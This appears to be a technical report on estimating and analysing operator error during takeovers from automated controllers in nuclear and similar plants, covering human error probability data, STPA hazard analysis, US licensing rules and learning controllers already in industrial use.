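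The teams agreed unusually well on a fifth task, which depended on the reactor tripping automatically. Eight of the nine HEPs were well within a factor of ten, and both ATHEANA teams gave the same figure. But every crew tripped the reactor by hand first, so nobody could check whether the teams were right.

Crews in both studies were responding to simulated accidents, where they could expect something to go wrong. Neither study covered the start of a takeover from normal operation, so the results are little help in estimating how often an operator on a quiet shift would notice that a controller had failed.

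### Why rare failures are hard to measure

Suppose a takeover fails with probability $p$. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent takeovers is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the true probability is below $p$, this chance has to be 5% or less:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| To show that the probability is below | Takeovers needed, with no failures |
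|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |

Showing that the failure probability is as low as 0.001 would take more than 200 experiments with fourteen crews each, with no failures. A single failure would raise the number of takeovers needed to about 4,700. If one design fails once in 1,000 takeovers and another fails twice, an experimenter would need about 23,500 runs with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

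Running the same crew through the same takeover many times would not show how well they handle an unexpected one, because they would soon expect it. Pooling results from many plants gives a larger sample, but the average may not apply to any one plant.

The small samples also make the Halden results a weak test of predictions for easy tasks. When none of the fourteen crews failed, the NRC calculated that the true human error probability (HEP) could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.13. Almost any prediction falls within that range, so a match is only weak evidence that a method is accurate.

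High probabilities are much easier to check than low ones, and many takeover estimates are high. For the storage tank, IDHEAS-ECA gave an HEP of 0.09 and SPAR-H gave 0.50. If fourteen crews tried the takeover, one or two would be expected to fail at an HEP of 0.09, and about seven at 0.50. An experimenter who chose 0.09 after three or fewer failures and 0.50 after four or more would be right about 97% of the time, whichever of the two was correct.

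### Databases of operator performance

Researchers can collect more data from training sessions that plants already run. The NRC's SACADA database records how crews perform in simulator training and under what conditions. HuREX, from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, extracts errors from simulator records and counts the opportunities for error, which event reports leave out.

Both break a session into small tasks, so observations accumulate quickly. Fifty crews that each read 60 instruments provide 3,000 readings. If none were wrong, that would suggest an error rate below 0.001 for reading an instrument, although readings by the same crew are not fully independent. But the probability of a failed takeover also depends on whether the operator thinks to look at the instrument and believes it, which this rate does not measure. Training data may also understate error rates, as Casner's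 tests of airline pilots suggest.

The NRC's IDHEAS-DATA draws on a wider range of evidence. A draft by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, combines nuclear operating and simulator data with data from other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement. It sorts them into 27 tables:

- Twenty tables cover the effect of one performance influencing factor each, such as noise or training.
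- One gives the lowest error rates found under good conditions.
- One covers factors in combination.
- Two cover the time tasks take.
- The other three cover dependence between actions, recovery from errors, and situations in which a large share of people failed.

Different kinds of data are hard to combine. An experiment on interrupted typists and a record of reactor operators may both show an effect of interruption, but someone has to judge whether it is the same effect. Xing and Chang (2018), in *Use of IDHEAS General Methodology to Incorporate Human Performance Data*, give mismatched formats as one reason human reliability analysis (HRA) had made little use of data.

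None of the 27 tables is specifically about takeovers from automation, so the share of the evidence that concerns them is hard to calculate, but it is probably small. *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors* (Radziszewski and Sakurahara, 2026) describes the data as coming mainly from conventional reactors and as relatively sparse for the conditions that more automation creates.

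### Do the factors add or multiply?

Even with good data on each factor, analysts would still have to decide how to combine them. IDHEAS-ECA calculates a base probability from three factors and adds up the effects of the other seventeen to get a multiplier. The NRC asked Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to check the basis for this. Baweja and colleagues reviewed earlier methods and interviewed eight people who had developed or studied those methods.

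The review found no precedent for dividing the factors into two groups. The developers agreed that some factors matter more than others, but had not treated them differently in their calculation. The review neither supported nor ruled out the division.

The evidence was mixed on whether to add or multiply the effects of the factors. Most older methods multiply them, which the developers generally described as a historical convention. The few papers that had examined the question favoured adding, but nearly all the developers believed that the factors affect each other, which might favour multiplying. Baweja and colleagues recommended experiments on how factors act together in groups of three.

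Even a simple test of whether the effects of two problems add or multiply would need many trials. Suppose people make errors 2% of the time under good conditions, and that a poor display or a poor procedure alone triples this to 6%. With both problems, the error rate would be 10% if the effects add and 18% if they multiply. Distinguishing between these rates would take about 130 trials with both problems present, even if the other error rates were known exactly. Running that many trials is feasible with students on a simple simulator, but difficult with licensed crews.

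### Uncertainty in the newest method

According to Radziszewski and Sakurahara, IDHEAS-ECA's guidance on uncertainty deals mostly with the time part of the human error probability (HEP) and covers the cognitive part much less. They used Bayesian inference to estimate how uncertain the cognitive part is when data are limited. They started by treating every value in a set range as equally likely, and used counts of errors and trials to narrow the range for each base probability and weight. They then calculated the HEP many times with values drawn from the resulting distributions.

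In three example cases, the 95th percentile of the human error probability was 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th percentile. The ratio was expected to be 5 to 10 where fewer than three data points supported an important factor.

These figures are preliminary because they come from a simplified formula and an invented data set of 21 entries designed to resemble the real one. The calculation also limited each weight to between 1 and 5, but two of IDHEAS-ECA's weights for problems with automation are 9 and 10, so the true uncertainty for takeovers could be larger.

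The calculation also assumes that the formula is right and that the analyst has described the situation correctly. In the tank example, the analyst's choice between two descriptions changed the HEP by a factor of about five, which is more than the spread in any of the three cases.

Radziszewski and Sakurahara searched for work published from 2020 to 2025 on microreactors, which are very small reactors that may be highly automated. They found eight publications that analysed human error quantitatively. Only one used a formal HRA method, and it applied SPAR-H's base probabilities without adjusting them for the situation.

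### Predicting awareness from data

Some researchers hope to avoid expert ratings by training models on records of operators' performance. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, built a model of situation awareness using 212 event reports from Chinese nuclear plants. Five experts rated eleven factors in each event, such as training and stress. The model then estimated the probability that operators had adequate awareness, and updated that estimate using measurements of their skin conductance and pupil size.

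The team tested the model on 41 people, 33 of them licensed operators, during a simulated tube rupture. They compared the model's estimates with scores from a test in which participants answer questions about what is happening while the simulation is paused. At the four points the team reports, the estimates were within about 2% of the scores.

The model's average error of 2.0% is weak evidence that it can track awareness, because the operators' awareness hardly changed during the test. Scores ranged only from 0.778 to 0.791, and guessing 0.77 every time would have given a slightly lower average error of 1.8%. A useful test would include operators who had lost track of the plant, to see whether the model could identify them.

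A separate neural network predicted how operators rated their own awareness, with an average error of about 14%. Self-ratings are a poor measure of awareness during takeovers, because operators can be out of the loop without knowing it. The crew at Three Mile Island, for example, would probably have overrated their understanding.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether either model predicts errors, and the reports they used leave out cases that operators handled well. InSight-R, the 2025 program by Xiao and colleagues, is closer to predicting errors because it uses mistakes recorded in a simulator, but it does not estimate their probability.

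### Ranking risks or relying on the numbers

A common defence of HRA is that its numbers do not have to be exact, because they are meant to show which risks matter most. Swain and Guttmann made a similar argument for THERP. The American study gives this defence some support, since most teams could tell hard tasks from easy ones.

A risk study ranks human failures against equipment failures, so the size of the human error probability (HEP) matters. Suppose a controller fails once in ten years and the operator's takeover has an HEP of 0.02. The failed takeover would then cause an accident about once in 500 years. If a pump failure causes the same accident once in 250 years, the pump looks like the bigger problem. But if the true HEP is 0.2, the failed takeover causes an accident about once in 50 years and should rank first. Forester and colleagues warn that wrongly ranked HEPs can lead a plant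 to fix the wrong problems. The risk of misranking is greatest for the hardest tasks, because analysts tended to underestimate their HEPs.

Many decisions also depend on a fixed limit. The NRC grades some inspection findings by how much they increase the yearly probability of core damage, with limits at one in a million, one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. Suppose a bad procedure raises an HEP from 0.01 to 0.04 in an accident that would occur once in 10,000 years and damage the core if the operators failed. The increase is three in a million, which falls in the second-lowest grade. If another team's HEPs were ten times as high, which is about how much teams using the same method differed, the finding would move up a grade.

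Xing and colleagues at the NRC write that the uncertainties in conventional methods are sometimes "large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions". The ranking defence works best when one team compares similar tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. When a decision depends on a limit, an analyst can repeat the calculation with the HEP ten times higher and ten times lower. If the decision stays the same, the disagreement between methods matters little. Otherwise, the plant needs better evidence about that takeover or a design that depends less on it.

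## Hazard analysis without probabilities

Engineers can reduce a plant's dependence on a takeover without knowing the exact human error probability (HEP), but they first have to find out what to change. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for this that requires no probabilities. The analyst looks for commands that would be unsafe, works out why a person or machine might give them, and changes the design to prevent it.

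STPA is meant to identify accidents in which the automation does what its designers intended. On China Airlines Flight 006, the autopilot worked as designed until the captain disconnected it, so a list of component failures would include the engine but not the autopilot.

### The four steps

For the storage tank, the analysis might run as follows:

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome the owner wants to avoid, such as damaged pumps or a flooded building. A hazard is a state of the plant that leads to a loss in the worst conditions, such as a level too low for the pumps or too high for the tank.
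2. **Draw the control structure.** This diagram shows who sends commands to whom and what information comes back. The operator chooses the mode and the target level, and in manual also positions the valve. The level transmitter reports to both the operator and the controller.
3. **List the unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard.
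4. **Find the causes.** The analyst works out why someone would give the unsafe command, and why a correct command might have no effect.

Step 3 might produce these cases for the operator's commands:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The operator leaves the controller in automatic after its level signal has failed |
| Wrongly given | The operator switches a working controller to manual because a second gauge is faulty |
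| Too early, too late or out of order | The operator switches to manual after the pumps have run dry |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The operator opens the valve to refill the tank and leaves it open until the tank overflows |

Switching to manual is right only in some conditions, so the analyst has to record the conditions along with the command. Many causes in step 4 of STPA are false beliefs about the plant, which can come from a bad reading, a missing reading or a misunderstood mode. A model checker can search for some of these causes automatically, but STPA can also include causes that are hard to model, such as the spoken reply at Arkansas Nuclear One.

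The analyst then turns each case into a requirement. The first row might become a rule that the controller must sound an alarm as soon as it loses its level signal.

### The transfer as the hazard

Mascherona and colleagues applied STPA to the transfer of control between a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system in small modular reactors. They defined the hazard as an inadequate transfer of responsibilities, in either direction, that leads to a loss of control over radioactive material, radiation exposure or waste.

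The analysis covers two arrangements. In one, the person and the machine share control, and the person can override the machine. In the other, the machine is in control under constant supervision, and the person intervenes in an emergency or when the machine requests it. The signs that a person should take over, called fallback triggers in the analysis, include a breached safety margin, a fault in the automation and conditions outside the plant's design.

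Their control structure has seven generic actions. The table gives examples of the unsafe cases they derived.

| Action | Unsafe if |
|---|---|
| Person watches for triggers | The person stops watching while the machine is in control, or keeps watching when it is time to act |
| Machine watches for triggers | It misses or misreads one, or stops watching before the takeover is complete |
| Machine requests a takeover | It makes no request, or makes one too late |
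| Person asks for control back | The person asks too late, or asks during a phase that the machine should control |
| Person overrides the machine | The person ignores a request, or takes over without understanding the plant's state |
| Person passes control to the machine | The person does so despite a trigger, or fails to when only the machine can control the plant safely |
| Machine overrides the person | It acts too late, or does nothing when the person is incapacitated |

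These cases interact when the machine waits until the plant is close to a limit before asking the operator to take over. An operator who takes over at once may not understand the situation, and one who stops to understand it may act too late. The table lists both responses as unsafe, so the machine has to make the request earlier, because training the operator to choose one response over the other would not solve the problem.

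STPA does not determine how much earlier the request must come. In the tank example, the pumps run dry 12 minutes after the controller fails, and 95% of crews can restore the level within 11.6 minutes of the request. For 95% of crews to succeed, the request must come within about 25 seconds of the failure. To turn "too late" into a requirement that engineers can test, the analyst needs data on how long crews take to respond.

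Mascherona and colleagues published only part of their list, and the four types of unsafe command suggest further cases. A machine could request a takeover when none is needed, interrupting a working controller and teaching operators to ignore requests. It could withdraw a request too soon, much as the stall warning on Air France 447 stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. It could also override a person who is acting correctly, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX.

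### What an AI-based controller adds

Most of the causes that Mascherona and colleagues list for the machine would also apply to a conventional controller. They include false readings, power loss, overheating and wrong assumptions in the software's requirements. The Rancho Seco control system, which had no AI, failed because it lost power.

Incomplete training data is a cause specific to controllers that have learned from examples. Designers of a conventional controller can write an explicit rule for giving up control, such as "switch to manual if the level signal is lost". A trained controller may not recognize a situation its training did not cover, which is when it most needs to request help. If the same trained model does the self-diagnosis, one gap in the data can cause both a bad command and a missing request. An independent monitor with simple fixed limits would reduce this risk.

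Mascherona and colleagues also note that AI systems can mistake noise for a signal, and that people find the systems' decisions hard to explain. An operator who cannot tell why the controller moved a valve will find it harder to judge whether to override it. The human causes are more familiar: too much or too little trust in the automation, poor training and distraction. The display may also be obstructed or switched off.

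Their analysis is generic, and they propose automated reactor start-up as a first case study. Until someone does that study, there is no evidence that their list is complete for a real reactor or that the remedies they suggest, such as structured handover procedures, would make takeovers safer. They also assume that AI is suitable for the job in principle and do not consider unforeseen behaviour.

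### Error probabilities or unsafe commands

At a workshop on STPA and related methods, Shin and Kim (2026) presented their case for moving from HEPs to unsafe control actions. Their example is the emergency cooling system of a small reactor designed by the US company NuScale. When the reactor trips, an eight-hour timer starts. When the timer runs out, valves open and coolant circulates by gravity between the reactor and the vessel around it. Operators can block the valves from opening during the eight hours, and can later release the block. They have good reason to block them if the reactor is not leaking, because opening the valves discharges coolant and leads to a long shutdown.

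An operator who does nothing gets opposite results depending on what happened earlier. Without a block, the cooling starts by itself. With a block in place, it never starts. Shin and Kim's analysis produced four unsafe cases:

| Command | If cooling is needed | If cooling is not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Block the automatic start | Unsafe to give | Unsafe to withhold |
| Release the block | Unsafe to withhold | Unsafe to give |

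If cooling is needed, the possible loss is core damage. Otherwise, the plant loses coolant and is shut down for a long time. STPA can include the lost coolant and the shutdown because the analyst chooses which losses to count.

Shin and Kim argue that human error probabilities (HEPs) suited operators who worked the equipment directly, whereas an operator who supervises automation mainly has to decide whether to let it act. To make that decision for the cooling system, the operator needs to know the plant's condition, how much time is left, whether anyone is testing the equipment and what the current procedure allows. Their control structure also includes maintenance staff and a disciplinary authority whose pressure might influence the operator.

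They acknowledge that specialists in human reliability analysis (HRA) know they need to study why operators take unnecessary actions. In their view, the demand for a number hinders this work because HRA is still part of risk studies that emphasize quantitative results.

The cooling example only partly supports this argument. A risk study of core damage would, by design, leave out the two cases in which cooling is not needed. It could include a failure to release the block as an ordinary omission. The remaining case, blocking cooling that the reactor needs, is the kind of error of commission that ATHEANA was designed to find. STPA produces all four cases quickly and systematically, but the example does not show that a good HRA would have missed the dangerous ones.

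### Why regulators still want numbers

A list of unsafe commands does not show which to fix first. Seven actions and four types of unsafe command give 28 combinations before the analyst considers causes or the details of a particular plant. Regulators also have to decide which parts of an application to examine closely.

The NRC uses risk calculations for this when a plant changes what its operators do, as Park, Mortenson and colleagues (2025), in *Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors*, explain. The calculations help determine how thoroughly reviewers examine each action. Two of the measures are:

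- **Risk achievement worth:** how many times higher the risk would be if the action always failed.
- **Fussell-Vesely importance:** the share of the present risk that involves failure of the action.

The next table uses the earlier example of a controller that fails once in ten years and a pump failure that causes the same accident once in 250 years. It shows how the measures change if the takeover's true HEP is 0.2 instead of 0.02.

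| | HEP of 0.02 | HEP of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per year | 0.006 | 0.024 |
| Accidents per year if the takeover always failed | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| Risk achievement worth | 17 | 4.3 |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 33% | 83% |

Both measures depend on the uncertain HEP, but the second row does not. An analyst could use STPA to find the takeovers that matter and then rank each one by how often an accident would happen if it always failed. This still requires failure rates for the equipment, but those are usually easier to estimate than a crew's behaviour in a rare situation. The ranking would show where the plant relies most on people, though not how well they would perform.

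Park and colleagues also describe weaknesses in the NRC's approach. It can miss safety-critical tasks that have low importance values, such as reopening a valve after a test. Some advanced reactors may not use core damage frequency as a measure, and data on human errors from older plants may not apply to them. The case for numerical risk estimates is therefore weakest for the new, highly automated plants that concern Shin and Kim.

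British practice combines both approaches. According to Mascherona and colleagues, the law requires a plant's owner to reduce risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and the owner can argue this without calculating a probability. But the remaining risk must also be tolerable, and owners normally demonstrate this by comparing calculated probabilities with numerical targets. Mascherona and colleagues propose using STPA to find causes, then applying good practice and safety margins, and adding a probability calculation if the regulator requires one.

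Software can make it easier to connect the two kinds of analysis. Shin and Kim describe TRACEIT, a tool from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute that stores the control structure as data on the signals between components. An analyst can mark one component, or everything in one room, as unavailable and trace the effects. Such a model of Rancho Seco should show that a failed power supply would stop the automatic controls and the manual stations together, provided someone had correctly entered their shared supply.

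A risk study could then use that result. For the tank, drawing the control structure would reveal that the controller and the operators share a level sensor, and a probability calculation would show how much a second gauge could reduce the risk.

### Plants designed to need nobody

Some designers of small reactors say that operators will have nothing urgent to do in an accident. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's report, by consultants at Risk Pilot, quotes NuScale as saying that its reactor needs no operator action for 72 hours after any accident it is designed to withstand. GE Hitachi makes a similar claim about its BWRX-300.

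The consultants caution that these statements mean only that the safety analysis does not rely on operators during that time. Staff would probably still check that the automatic and passive systems (passive systems use natural effects such as gravity instead of pumps) had started, keep cooling pools full and step in if a system failed.

People can also disable these systems before an accident. HRA has concentrated on errors made after something goes wrong. The consultants expect latent errors, such as a technician leaving a valve closed after a test, to matter more in small reactors. Operators who are out of the loop may also be less able to notice and correct such errors. Leaving the emergency feedwater valves shut at Three Mile Island was probably an error of this kind.

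Existing methods do not estimate the probability of latent errors consistently. *Risk Analysis of an Advanced Human-System Interface* (Park, Bao and colleagues, 2023) used three human reliability analysis methods to calculate the probability that a technician miscalibrates an instrument. The results ranged from 0.00005 with SPAR-H to 0.003 with a Korean method, a factor of about 60. The highest estimate for leaving a valve in the wrong position after a test was about 30 times the lowest.

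There will not soon be enough operating experience to settle these differences. The Swedish report lists only two commercial small modular reactor plants in operation, one in China and one on a barge in Russia.

In *Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors*, Mortenson and Kovesdi of Idaho National Laboratory reject the idea that more automation would leave no important human actions to review. They define an important action as one that directly affects any system the safety analysis relies on, so maintenance, training or manufacturing can count. This definition covers the technician with the valve, but they admit that "in some ways, anything can be" important under it, so a reviewer needs some way to rank the actions.

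The hazards of a takeover also depend heavily on what designers expect operators to do when the automation reaches its limits. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026) distinguishes plants where operators may have to intervene in unforeseen conditions from those where they can only shut the reactor down. In the first kind, operators need to understand what the automation has been doing. In the second, they take over with a single command, so they have far fewer ways to make a mistake. They can still give the command too late or unnecessarily, and they may have to deal with whatever prevents the shutdown from working.

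Remote operation adds a communication link to the control structure. Morrow and Hughes Green, both of the NRC, want this link to remain reliable during cyberattacks and poor connections. They also warn that operators may act on the wrong reactor, and that distributed teams may hesitate or issue conflicting commands if nobody has clear authority.

An analysis of one tank would not reveal hazards that arise when one operator supervises many identical plants. Suppose the operator is responsible for ten tanks, and each takeover takes 6 minutes. Independent failures would rarely overlap, but a faulty software update could disable all ten controllers at once. The operator would finish the second takeover just as the 12 minutes ran out, and the pumps at the other eight tanks would run dry.

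### What the US rules require

The NRC's Part 53 rule, which separates plants that rely on people to mitigate accidents from those that do not, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society. eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) gives the requirements:

- In both classes, licensed operators must be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they are.
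- Applicants must describe how they divide each safety function among people, automation, active and passive equipment, and the reactor's inherent characteristics.
- Plants that rely on people must justify their staffing with human factors analyses.
- Plants that do not rely on people must still have enough operators to monitor fuelled reactors continually.

The shutdown requirement leaves operators one way to take over, even in the most automated plants. A remote operator needs the communication link to do this.

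Rules for the smallest reactors may go further. On 1 May 2026 the NRC proposed a separate Part 57 in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). It would allow applicants to include off-site or autonomous operation in their designs, and Power Magazine reports that it could let one licensed operator oversee a fleet of reactors. Part 57 appears to have still been a proposal in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under a presidential order to speed up licensing.

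The NRC is still working out how to review such plants. Its *Research Information Letters* (2026) include an April letter on remote operation and a May letter on autonomous operation. A third, on dividing functions between people and machines, had no publication date as of late August. Idaho National Laboratory's *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies* surveys the designs that reviewers may have to assess and leaves recommendations for new guidance to later reports.

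### Learning controllers already in use

In 2025, Mascherona and colleagues wrote that nuclear plants had yet to share control of hazardous processes, such as the chain reaction, between people and advanced automation. Other industries have already deployed controllers that learn from data.

In early 2022, an AI system from the Japanese company Yokogawa controlled a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant for 35 days. It adjusted valves that operators had worked by hand because conventional controllers could not manage the process. The plant adopted the system permanently the following year. At first, the operators who might have to take over had recently done the job themselves. As they leave or lose practice, the plant will face the problem that Bainbridge described in 1983.

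In 2018, Google gave a learning system direct control of the cooling in several data centres. The system chose new settings every five minutes, and the local control system checked them against safety limits before applying them. Operators could switch the cooling from AI control back to conventional rules at any time. A hazardous plant could use the same arrangement, although an overheated data centre is much less dangerous than a damaged reactor.

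Falling back on a simpler controller gives the operator more time to understand what has happened. For the tank, the learning system could hand control of the valve to an ordinary proportional-integral controller. That controller would have to track the valve position to avoid a jump, and it would need a level reading that the original fault had not corrupted. Limiting the learning system's commands would not be enough on its own, because a command within the limits can still be wrong for the tank's actual level.

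The simpler controller also adds a mode. An operator who sees "automatic" on the display needs to know which of the two controllers is active, since they may respond differently to the same change of target. If the simpler controller then fails as well, the operator takes over the tank after an earlier transfer they may not have noticed.
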